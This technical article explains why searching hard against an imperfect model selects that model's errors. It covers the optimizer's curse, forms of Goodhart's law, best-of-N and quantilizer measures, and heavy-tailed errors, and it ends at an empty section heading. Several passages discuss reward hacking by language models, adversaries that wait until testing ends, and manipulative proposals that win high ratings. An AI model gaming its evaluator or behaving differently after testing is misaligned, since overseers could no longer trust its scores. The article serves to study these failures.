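# Limiting how hard a system optimizes against an imperfect model

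## Why searching with an imperfect model finds its errors

Many computer systems choose actions by search: they generate candidate options, use a model to predict how each would turn out, score the predictions and carry out the option with the highest score. The models are never exactly right. An error in a model does little harm if the system's choices don't depend on it, but a search for the highest score favors options whose predicted scores are too high, and a longer search finds more of them. Statisticians, economists and roboticists have all run into this problem. AI safety researchers worry about it because they expect AI systems to search harder and over a wider range of actions, and some propose limiting how hard a system may search, in addition to building better models.

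### A planner and its simulator

A robot that carries boxes across a warehouse might rely on a planner, a program that decides where the robot goes. The planner produces candidate routes, runs each one through a simulator of the warehouse and sends the robot along the one with the best result. The simulator is a world model, meaning anything a system uses to predict what a plan would do. According to *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of how such models fail (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a world model may consist of physical equations, hand-written rules, recorded data or parts learned from experience. The evaluator is whatever scores the candidates, which here is the simulator together with a rule that rewards short trips and penalizes collisions. A route's proxy score is the number the evaluator gives it, and its true value is how good the route is when the robot drives it.

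Suppose the simulator's map lacks one low pallet in the middle of the floor. Wang and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from its sensors, the model predicts a clear path, and the planner picks that path too late for the robot to stop. How much damage the missing pallet does depends on how the planner chooses one route from many, and we can calculate it with basic probability.

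A probability distribution lists everything that might happen and the chance of each, with the chances adding up to one. Suppose the planner draws its routes at random from a distribution based on the routes that human drivers usually take, and one route in a thousand runs through the pallet. If the robot follows the first route drawn, it has a 0.1 percent chance of crashing. If a crash costs 5,000 dollars, the expected value of the loss (the average over all possibilities, weighted by their chances) is 5 dollars a trip. This holds even if nobody knows about the pallet. A base distribution is a way of producing candidates that is trusted because people have reason to think it rarely produces a harmful one.

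If the planner instead tests several routes and keeps the one that scores best in the simulator, it will choose the route through the pallet whenever that route is among them, because it is the shortest way across the floor. The chance of this is about 1 percent with ten routes and 63 percent with a thousand. With a thousand routes, the expected loss is about 3,200 dollars a trip, up from 5 dollars with a single route. The simulator is as accurate as before, but its one mistake now determines the planner's choice most of the time. Selecting a candidate because the evaluator overrates it is called exploitation, a term that doesn't imply intention.

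### Score, value and error

Most models have no single gaping hole of this kind. They have a great many errors of different sizes, and selection works on those too. For each candidate,

proxy score = true value + error,

where the error is positive if the evaluator overrates the candidate and negative if it underrates it. A candidate can reach the top of the ranking by being good, by being overrated, or by some of each. The search has only the sum to go on, so it favours large errors just as it favours large values. The errors may average zero over all the candidates and still be well above zero, on average, for the winner.

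Decision analysts, who compare options by their estimated value, call this the optimizer's curse. The name comes from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which shows that a person who picks the option with the highest estimate and takes that estimate at face value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased. In the paper's illustration, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is the true value plus random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates overstates the option's value by 0.85 on average.

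The optimizer's curse is worst when the options have similar true values and the estimates are noisy. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced some faulty simulation results in the original paper, the expected disappointment is 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one unit apart, and 0.07 when they are three units apart. Over the same range, the chance of picking the best option rises from one in three to 98 percent.

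Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian adjustment to each estimate, using prior beliefs about such options, which in practice means pulling the estimate towards a typical value. This removes the disappointment in principle. But in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that the calculation is very often too hard to carry out, and that its result can be trusted only if the prior beliefs were reasonably accurate.

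The option with the highest score can be a good choice even if its score is too high. If the model's only errors are ordinary random noise, that option is still the best bet, as Garrabrant (2017) points out in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and limiting the search would only lose value. This depends on very large errors being very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether further optimization becomes useless or harmful depends on how often extreme errors occur. A section below covers this question.

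It also depends on the errors being noise, and many are not. A learned model can be wrong in the same direction on every case of a certain kind. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined what happens when the same model is used to pick a policy and to estimate how good it is. They built an artificial version of the problem of assigning refugees to cities so that as many as possible find work, and made sure that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method still gave an estimated gain of about 60 percent, within the range of 22 to 75 percent reported in published studies of the real problem.

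Analysts often fit one model to choose the policy and a second, on separate data, to judge it, so that the second does not share the first one's accidental errors. Bastani and colleagues show that this safeguard fails when both models are biased in the same direction, for instance because the fitting method pulls predictions towards zero wherever data are thin. This bias can be tiny on the historical data and large on the unusual cases that an optimized policy creates. The real refugee programmes may still have brought benefits. After Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the teams concerned, one team developed estimates that do not rely on a predictive model and used them to establish gains.

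### When more search makes the plan worse

The optimizer in the refugee example does no better than chance, but an optimizer can also do worse as it searches harder. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested planners that search inside learned world models, which are neural networks that predict the state of a scene after a series of actions. One task is to get through a door between two rooms. The planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30, and repeats. After each round, the researchers ran the current plan in a simulator, which represented the real world in this experiment, while the neural network was the imperfect model.

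Over 148 such problems, the success rate rose to 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60. The network's predictions kept improving throughout. On each of the 61 problems where the researchers could compare an earlier plan that worked with a final plan that failed, the network scored the failing plan higher.

The harm from searching depends on the particular model and task, and the amount of searching alone does not predict it. Tian and colleagues tried thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent, and in two of those it failed on none.

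### Four forms of Goodhart's law

A saying from economics covers the general pattern. Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which a proxy and a goal can come apart:

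- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it, which is the optimizer's curse again.
- Extremal: selection pushes into regions where the relation between proxy and goal that held in ordinary cases no longer holds.
- Causal: the act of intervening changes the relation, as when somebody places windmills with the help of a wind model and the windmills alter the wind.
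- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy or manipulates it.

Most proposals for limiting search address the extremal form. Garrabrant illustrates it with points scattered on a plane so that their two coordinates tend to rise together, with every point outside a large circle discarded. If you draw a few points and keep the one with the largest horizontal coordinate, its vertical coordinate will probably be high too. If you draw enormously many, the one you keep will be at the far right edge of the circle, where the vertical coordinate is close to zero. The coordinates are correlated, but at the edge only the circle's boundary matters. For such cases, he advises taking an option with a high score, but not one so high that it leads somewhere very unlike the situations in which the score proved reliable.

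Demski and Garrabrant write that, roughly speaking, the four forms begin to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. They offer this as a rule of thumb without measurements behind it, and the order need not hold in every system. Their reasons are clearest for the last two. A proxy may show no sign of extremal failure under weak optimization. Adversaries have reason to wait until testing is over, and a search may have to be powerful before it turns up a candidate that itself works against the goal. If they are right, success against the milder forms is poor evidence about the others. The door-finding planner's early results were misleading in the same way, because more search produced better plans for the first eleven rounds.

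### Why limit the search and not only repair the model

When someone can find the flaw in a model, fixing it is usually better than limiting the search. Tian and colleagues traced the failures in the door task to training data in which some recorded positions disagreed with the accompanying images. After further training on corrected positions, the success rate was 82 percent, up from 39 percent for the original model. But they tested plans in a simulator, where a failed plan does no damage and every failure can be seen. A robot in a warehouse has no such simulator, and the model's own predictions may give little warning of failure. In the same experiments, the predicted distance to the goal separated failing plans from successful ones scarcely better than chance.

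Ordinary testing can also miss errors that a search may find. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a permanent catastrophe, distinguishes an error that looks small on tested examples from an error with a known bound over every available policy. Only the bound gives reliable protection. If no plan's score is off by more than *e*, the top-scoring plan may be overrated by *e* and the best plan underrated by *e*, so the chosen plan is at most 2*e* worse than the best one, however long the search. A test on a thousand typical plans supplies no such bound, because it measures the average error among typical plans, and the search may choose a plan unlike them.

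*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to base AI safety on formal proof by equipping AI systems with a world model, a safety specification that describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification. The certificate holds only relative to the world model. If the warehouse map lacks the pallet, the robot could hit the pallet even with a flawless proof that it will hit nothing on the map.

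Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and give a simple way to account for model error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of one in ten thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 90 percent. The bound holds only if ε applies to the plan that the search selected. An error rate measured on ordinary plans will be too low if the search favoured this plan because of an error in the model.

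They answer the general worry by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so people can inspect them and attach uncertainty to them. That is a good reason to build world models carefully, but there is still a case for limiting the search. Their own proposal includes a limit, since it requires a safety specification that a system can satisfy completely, which ends the pressure to optimize further. Limiting the search doesn't require anyone to know where the model's flaws are, but it discards good plans along with overrated ones.

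Designers can limit how hard a system optimizes in several ways. They can cap the number of candidates it considers or stop the search early. They can have it pick at random from the better-scoring part of a base distribution, as a quantilizer does, or make a candidate's chance of being picked rise only gradually with its score. They can also add noise to the evaluator's answers, limit how many it gives, or keep track of how much selection a long series of decisions has applied.

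## Measuring how strongly a system optimizes

Limiting how hard a system optimizes requires a way to measure it. One measure is the number of candidates the system tests. This is easy to count, but two systems that test the same number can make very different choices, so researchers also compare the distribution of a system's choices with the base distribution.

### Comparing the choices with the base distribution

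In the warehouse, testing a thousand routes raised the chance of driving into the pallet from 0.1 percent to 63 percent, making that route 632 times likelier. This number is the route's density ratio, the probability that the system chooses it divided by its probability under the base distribution. A ratio of one means that selection has not changed a candidate's probability, and a ratio of zero means that the system never chooses that candidate. The largest ratio over all candidates is the worst-case multiplier, because selection has made no candidate likelier by more than that factor.

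The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is an average. Write P(x) for the probability of candidate x under the base distribution and Q(x) for its probability after selection. Then

KL = Σ Q(x) · log(Q(x) / P(x)),

which is the logarithm of the density ratio, averaged over the system's actual choices. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when selection changes nothing.

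The chi-squared divergence is the average of (Q(x)/P(x) − 1)² under the base distribution P. It equals the average density ratio Q(x)/P(x) of the chosen candidates, minus one. A few very large ratios affect it much more than they affect the KL divergence, which averages the logarithms of the ratios.

These measures can disagree about which of two systems optimizes harder. Suppose a system raises the chance of a one-in-a-million candidate to 1 percent and scales all the others down proportionally. The largest density ratio is 10,000 and the chi-squared divergence is about 100, but the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. Picking the better of two random draws has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, more than twice as much, though it makes no candidate more than twice as likely.

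### The best of N candidates

Best-of-N means drawing N candidates from the base distribution and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. To find its density ratio, let u be the share of the base distribution that scores lower than a given candidate, so a candidate with u = 0.9 scores higher than 90 percent of random draws. If no two candidates tie, the u of a random draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of N draws falls below a given u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. The density of the winner's u is the derivative of this, N·u^(N−1). The base distribution has density 1 on this scale, so this is also the density ratio.

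The ratio is largest at the very top of the ranking, where it equals N. For N = 1,000 it is 368 at the edge of the top thousandth, and by u = 0.99 it has dropped to 0.04. The KL divergence is the average of log N + (N−1)·log u over the winners. The average of log u is −1/N, which gives

KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

For N = 1,000 this is 5.91 nats. The chi-squared divergence is (N−1)²/(2N−1), or about 499.

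A quantilizer with q = 0.001, which picks at random from the top thousandth of the base distribution, also has a largest ratio of 1,000. Every candidate in the top thousandth has a ratio of 1,000 and every other candidate has a ratio of zero, so the KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.91 nats. That is one nat more than for best-of-1,000, because a thousand random draws miss the top thousandth 37 percent of the time, and the system then picks a lower-ranked candidate.

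KL divergence grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 candidates raises the divergence from 5.91 to 10 nats, while the largest density ratio becomes sixty times larger.

For years, papers on language models used log N − (N−1)/N as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one answer scores higher. When N is large, best-of-N almost always returns the better answer, but this makes that answer at most twice as likely as before. The true KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

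The formula is nearly right when each output is rare. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is too high by at most 2N(N−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. When N = 1,000 and δ is one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the upper bound beyond finite sets of outputs and shows that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and no two outputs have the same score.

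Duplicates are the extreme case. If a program draws one candidate, makes 999 copies, scores all thousand and keeps the best, its choice is still a random draw from the base distribution, so every density ratio is one and the KL divergence is zero.

The density ratio is still at most N, whatever rule the system uses to pick among the N draws. The system can only choose a candidate that was drawn, and the probability that a given candidate appears in N draws is at most N times its base probability. This argument also holds when there are ties or copies.

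### Accepting the first candidate that passes

Many systems have no fixed N. For example, a programming assistant may write versions of a program until one passes the tests. Let *a* be the pass rate, the share of the base distribution that passes the tests. The chance that the process ends at try k with a particular passing candidate x is (1−a)^(k−1)·P(x), since the first k−1 tries must all fail. Summing over k gives the total probability of ending with x, which is P(x)/a.

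If a system samples candidates until one passes a check, and a fraction *a* of candidates pass, then each passing candidate has a density ratio of 1/*a* and the KL divergence is log(1/*a*). The expected number of tries is also 1/*a*, so it equals the density ratio. For example, if one program in a thousand passes a set of tests, the system needs a thousand tries on average, and selection makes each passing program a thousand times more likely, whether it passes because it is correct or because the tests have a gap. When the check is whether a candidate scores in the top thousandth, the resulting distribution is the same as that of the 0.001-quantilizer.

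The number of tries in a single run is a poor measure of selection strength. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, about one run in ten finishes within a hundred tries. Selection is just as strong in those runs, because a program that passes on the third try comes from the same distribution as one that passes on the three-thousandth. A developer can estimate the strength by dividing the total number of tries by the total number of passes over many runs. This assumes that each try is an independent draw from the same base distribution. If the system uses earlier failures to revise its next attempt, the average number of tries no longer equals the density ratio.

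### Exponential tilting

Best-of-N and pass-or-fail checks both work on a series of draws. Exponential tilting reweights the whole base distribution at once, by multiplying each candidate's probability by exp(β × score) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one:

Q(x) = P(x) · exp(β · score(x)) / Z,

where Z is the rescaling constant. If one candidate scores a point higher than another and β is 2, tilting makes it e², or about 7.4, times likelier relative to the other. A β of zero leaves the base distribution as it was, and as β grows the choice concentrates on the highest scores.

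Tilting matters in theory because, as Mroueh shows, the tilted distribution maximizes the average score minus 1/β times the KL divergence, so no other distribution with the same KL divergence has a higher average score. Tilting is hard to do exactly because a language model would have to sum over every possible continuation of a text to choose its next word (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*).

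β on its own says little about strength, because its effect depends on the units of the score. If a developer multiplies every score by ten and leaves β alone, the tilt is ten times as strong. Notation varies as well: Beirami and colleagues use β for the reciprocal, so that a larger β in their paper means weaker optimization.

When scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, tilting shifts the curve up by β without changing its shape, and the KL divergence is β²/2. A β of 3.44 gives 5.92 nats, almost the same as best-of-1,000. But tilting makes a candidate six standard deviations above the original average about 2.5 million times more likely, and this factor keeps growing with the score, while best-of-1,000 can't make any candidate more than 1,000 times more likely. If all the scores lie within a range of width R, tilting can make a candidate at most exp(βR) times more likely.

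A finite sample also limits how far tilting can go. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) approximates tilting by applying the weights to a pool of 8,192 responses per prompt. Relative to that pool, no response can become more than 8,192 times likelier, and the KL divergence can't exceed 9.01 nats, however large β is.

| Selection rule | Largest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
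|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 |
| 0.001-quantilizer, or first to pass a check with a 0.1 percent pass rate | 1,000 | 6.91 | 999 |
| Tilting with β = 3.44, bell-curve scores with standard deviation 1 | no limit | 5.92 | about 140,000 |
| One-in-a-million candidate raised to 1 percent | 10,000 | 0.08 | about 100 |

### Bits of optimization

A common measure in writing about AI risk scores a single outcome. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) defines optimization power as the base-two logarithm of one over the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. The second-best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good. A one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits. Luck counts too, so a single random draw averages about 1.4 bits when there are no ties.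 The best of 1,000 draws averages 10.8 bits.

The number of bits depends on whether routes are ranked by proxy score or by true value. By proxy score, the route through the pallet is in the top thousandth, which is about 10 bits of optimization. By true value, it is the worst route, so every route is at least as good and it measures zero bits. A limit on optimization strength applies to the bits measured by proxy score.

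Measured optimization strength also depends on the starting point. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces Yudkowsky's count of outcomes with their probability under a default distribution, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing. One reader objected that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the result depends mostly on the choice of default. Density ratios and KL divergence have the same problem because they measure only the distance from the base distribution. If a company has already trained the candidate-generating system to score well, none of these measures includes the effect of that training.

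### Outcome and effort

In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, readers complained that his measure ignores the number of trials. Two of their examples show that a system's score can differ greatly from the effort it makes. In one, a program must print ten million binary digits with no two neighbors alike. Only two such strings exist, so printing either scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can do it. In the other, an AI's only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip. It can score at most about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then uses the resources of a star to check that the coin is gone.

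Yudkowsky answered that he meant to measure something other than effort. He added that the string would be as hard to find as the bits suggest for someone who guessed at random and learned only whether each guess was right. It looks easy because a person sees the pattern at once.

The same gap appears in training. In reinforcement learning, a developer changes the model itself in small steps so that its outputs score higher. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models this way against reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the KL divergence from that model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

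A bell curve of scores shows why this can happen. If every step moves the curve up by the same amount, doubling the steps doubles the shift and quadruples the KL divergence from the starting distribution. A weak optimizer that moves the curve by 0.01 standard deviations a step needs 344 steps to shift it by 3.44, while a strong one that moves it by 0.344 needs ten. Both end with the same distribution, 5.92 nats from where they started, so we can't judge how far a system has optimized from the number of steps alone.

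Gao and colleagues also advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. They found that reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-N, both to improve answers and to reach the point where further optimization made them worse. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the score, such as writing longer sentences, which raises KL divergence without selecting for high scores. A small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL divergence. The two methods' results looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores.

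Density ratios, KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and bits measure the outcome of selection, regardless of how the system searched. The number of candidates, training steps and computing time measure effort, while β is a setting whose strength depends on the scale of the scores. A limit on effort is still useful when a rule connects effort to outcome. One such rule is that choosing among N independent draws can't raise any candidate's probability more than N-fold. Computing time and training steps have no general rule of this kind, so a developer who limits them has to measure how far each system's choices have moved.

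## How the expected error grows with the number of candidates

Best-of-N can make a candidate up to N times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw. Whether this helps or hurts depends on which candidates score highest. Simple probability models of value and error show how the selected candidate changes as N grows. These models can give opposite results even when they would look alike on a few thousand ordinary candidates.

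### When errors follow a bell curve

Suppose that true values and errors are independent, meaning that knowing a candidate's value doesn't help predict its error, and that each follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Then the proxy score, which is their sum, is also normal, with a variance of two and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

On average, the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. The score has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the best of a thousand candidates scores about 1.41 × 3.24, or 4.58. Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The winner's true value and its error therefore both average 1.09 with ten candidates, 1.77 with a hundred and 2.29 with a thousand. As the number of candidates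 grows, the score overstates the winner's value by more, but that value also rises.

With a noisier evaluator, the selected candidate's true value still grows with the number of candidates, but more slowly. The true value's expected share of the score is its variance divided by the variance of the score. If true values have a standard deviation of 1 and errors have one of 3, that share is one tenth. The highest-scoring of a thousand candidates then scores 10.25 on average, of which 1.03 is true value and 9.22 is error.

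Value still accounts for its share of the score as scores rise because large deviations in a bell curve quickly become rare. A score of 8 could come from a value of 4 and an error of 4, or from a value of 0 and an error of 8, but the even split is almost nine million times more likely. As Kwa and Thomas (2023) explain in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an extreme in either part is so unlikely that the most likely high scorers have a moderate amount of each.

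The growth is also slow. For any positive number t, exp(t × largest draw) is at most the sum of exp(t × draw) over all N draws. Each term of that sum averages exp(t²/2), so the average of exp(t × largest draw) is at most N·exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms (Jensen's inequality allows this step) gives

expected maximum ≤ (log N)/t + t/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log N), where it equals √(2 log N). For a thousand draws, the bound is 3.72 and the exact value is 3.24, and the relative gap between them shrinks as N grows. The exact value rises to only 4.86 for a million draws.

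Aouad and colleagues use the same argument to show that limited training data can stop the growth in value. In their model, people have compared M pairs of responses, and each response has a probability p of being a possible answer to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about responses outside those pairs. If true values are normal with standard deviation σ, no selection rule can beat the average response by more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). With 10,000 comparisons and a p of 1 percent, the limit is 3.26 standard deviations, about what a perfect evaluator would gain by picking the best of a thousand responses.

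### A rare flaw that outranks everything

Now suppose that a small share p of candidates has a flaw that puts them above all others in the ranking. The pallet missing from the warehouse map is one example. A single draw avoids the flaw with probability 1 − p, and N independent draws all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that the winner is flawed is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each candidate independently has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 1 percent with a hundred candidates, 9.5 percent with a thousand and 63 percent with ten thousand. While the number of candidates N is much smaller than 1/p, this chance is close to N × p, so ten times as many candidates make an error almost ten times as likely.

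The benefit of searching grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so the risk of picking a flawed one soon outweighs it. Suppose that sound candidates have normal values and errors, as before, and that a flawed candidate's value is 100 standard deviations below average. If the probability p that a candidate is flawed is 1 in 10,000, the expected result is best at around 30 candidates, where it is 1.14 standard deviations above average. It falls to 0.76 with a hundred candidates and −7.4 with a thousand.

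When a flaw adds only a fixed bonus to the score, it takes more candidates before the winner is usually flawed. Suppose flawed candidates' scores follow the same bell curve as the others, moved up by three standard deviations. Among 50,000 candidates there are about five flawed ones, and the best of them scores about as high as the best sound one, 4.2 standard deviations above the sound average. Among a million there are about a hundred flawed ones, and the best of them averages 5.5, against 4.9 for the best sound one, so the winner is usually flawed. A developer who stopped at a few thousand candidates would seldom see a flawed winner.

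### Heavy-tailed errors

Some errors have no single identifiable cause but vary widely in size. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if large errors become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. The table shows the average size of the largest of N errors for three distributions, in standard deviations above the mean error. In the power law used here, doubling the size of a large error makes it eight times rarer.

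| Distribution of errors | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 4.86 |
| Exponential | 1.93 | 4.19 | 6.49 | 13.4 |
| Power law | 1.67 | 5.53 | 13.9 | 155 |

How the winner's true value changes as the system tests more candidates depends on how much rarer an error becomes when it is one point larger. Suppose again that true values are normal with a standard deviation of one, and that errors are exponential, also with a standard deviation of one. Each extra point then makes an error e (about 2.7) times rarer, however large it already is. Among candidates with the same high score, one whose value is a point higher has an error a point smaller, and that error is e times more common. Weighting the true values this way is exponential tilting with β = 1, which moves their bell curve up by one standard deviation. The winner's expected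 value therefore levels off at one standard deviation above average, however many candidates the system tests.

With normal errors, each extra point of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so the winner's value keeps rising as candidates are added. With power-law errors, the reduction shrinks toward zero. An error of 101 is only about 4 percent rarer than an error of 100, so a very high score gives almost no information about value. In this example, a candidate that scores 40 has an expected value only about 0.1 above average.

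Kwa and Thomas call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The winner's expected true value first rises with selection and then falls back to the average of the base distribution, as if nobody had selected at all. The proof that they later published with Garriga-Alonso, in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), requires four conditions:

- Value and error are independent.
- The average value is finite.
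- The errors are subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
- Extreme values are much rarer than extreme errors. The chance that value exceeds t must shrink faster than the chance that error exceeds t, by more than a factor of t.

By contrast, they also prove that the expected value grows without limit if value has a finite average and no upper bound, and each extra point of error is rarer than the last by a factor that itself grows without limit, as with normal errors. Heavy-tailed errors don't always cause failure either. If value has a much heavier tail than error, nearly all of the selection goes toward raising value.

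These theorems concern candidates whose score exceeds a rising threshold. They also apply to best-of-N, which has no set threshold, because the runner-up's score acts as one. Given that score, the winner is distributed like a random candidate that scores higher, and the runner-up's score rises without limit as N grows.

The expected value of the highest-scoring candidate can rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows. Suppose values and errors are independent and standard normal, but each candidate also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a glitch that adds a huge, varying amount to its score, unrelated to its value. If any candidates have glitches, the one with the largest glitch wins, and its expected value is only average. The winner's expected value is 1.09 with ten candidates, 1.76 with a hundred and 2.07 with a thousand. It then falls to 1.00 with ten thousand and practically to zero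 with a hundred thousand.

### When value and error are linked

When errors are independent of true values, selecting candidates by score is never worse on average than drawing one at random, though a long search can lose what a short one gained. For any fixed error, requiring a candidate's score to exceed a threshold means requiring its value to exceed some other threshold, which can't lower its average value. This is true for every size of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful.

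If the evaluator's error depends on a plan's true value, the winner can be worse than a random candidate even if the evaluator is unbiased, as Kwa and Thomas point out. Suppose the evaluator scores good plans exactly but misjudges bad ones, with larger errors for worse plans. A plan worth −10 is equally likely to score 100 or −120, so its average score is correct. If good and bad plans are equally common, and each point further from zero makes a plan e times rarer, plans worth −10 are far more common than plans worth 100. Nearly every plan that scores 100 is then a bad one that the evaluator misjudged.

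Kwa and colleagues show that light tails are not enough to prevent this. In one of their examples, values are normally distributed. Errors are also normal, with a larger spread, but they affect only candidates within one standard deviation of the average, and the evaluator scores the rest perfectly. If errors had affected all candidates equally, the winner's value would have grown without limit. Instead, the highest scores go to mediocre candidates with large errors, because excellent candidates have no errors to raise their scores. The evaluator's greater accuracy on the best candidates therefore makes the final choice worse. The paper gives the limit of the winner's value as 0. It should be 1, because a high score favors the best of the mediocre candidates, but in either case the value stops growing.

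Critics also find independence the hardest assumption to accept. A reviewer of Kwa and Thomas's essay argued that a proxy usually fails because it behaves differently in different situations. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they would not in a world full of artificial faces. A research proposal that manipulates its readers with superhuman skill would likewise get a high rating for reasons unrelated to random noise. Kwa and Thomas themselves call independence a very strong assumption. More complicated plans probably have larger effects, good or bad, and are harder to judge. Some excellent plans may be easier to judge, though, since a computer can check a formal proof efficiently.

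Even a fall back to the average can be disastrous if the average is over outcomes rather than actions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates this with two robots. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, since random actions are mostly harmless and doing harm takes skill. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function will work to bring about whatever outcome that function ranks highest, which is probably terrible and may look nothing like the world we know.

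In the paper's simplest model, each possible outcome has a low probability of being safe, say 1 percent, while a randomly chosen policy has a higher probability of leading to a safe outcome, say 99 percent. An agent that knows its environment perfectly picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. If the proxy reward is unrelated to safety, the agent ends up safe 1 percent of the time, far less often than the random policy.

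Marklund and colleagues prove that keeping an agent safe takes a great deal of information about what people want. If each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a million, a proxy that keeps the agent safe half the time must contain at least 2.3 million bits of it. Any single safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the proxy has to identify safe alternatives for a vast number of situations. They expect the number of bits to be far larger for a real coding agent.

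This bound is large only if no single outcome is usually attainable. If the agent could almost always reach one known safe outcome, such as switching itself off without side effects, the bound would be only a few bits. The paper extends the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a reward, and argues that grouping won't help much because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. That argument is weaker for a broad group such as "the agent does nothing of importance", which an agent could reach in nearly any environment.

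### Taking the best or accepting the first that passes

A system can avoid ranking altogether by accepting the first plan that passes a fixed check. Suppose that plans which are harmful and still pass the check make up 1 in 10 million of the base distribution. If 1 plan in 10,000 passes, the harmful share of accepted plans is

(1/10,000,000) ÷ (1/10,000) = 1/1,000,

or 0.1 percent. If only one in a million passes, the share is 10 percent. At one in 10 million, every accepted plan would be harmful.

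If a system draws plans independently and accepts the first that passes, the number of draws doesn't change its chance of choosing a harmful one. With a pass rate of 1 in 10,000, that chance is 0.1 percent even when 100 million plans are available, because the system normally stops long before it has tried them all. If the system instead takes the best of N plans, and the same harmful plans outrank everything else, the chance is 0.1 percent with 10,000 candidates, 9.5 percent with a million and more than 99.99 percent with 100 million. A system that collects every passing plan and then picks the highest scorer is also maximizing.

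The pass rate can fall because the task is harder or because the check is stricter. A harder task leaves fewer plans that do the job, but the harmful plans that slip through a gap in the check may be as common as before, so a larger share of the passing plans may be harmful. A stricter check also raises that share if it rejects a larger proportion of the adequate plans than of the harmful ones. It leaves the share unchanged if the proportions are equal, and lowers it if it rejects a larger proportion of the harmful plans, for example by closing the gap.

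Raising a threshold is also a form of optimization. Kwa and colleagues note that their threshold model could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. If the agent's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of value, the average value of the actions it accepts gets closer to the average of the base distribution as the bar for "acceptable" rises.

### What ordinary samples can't show

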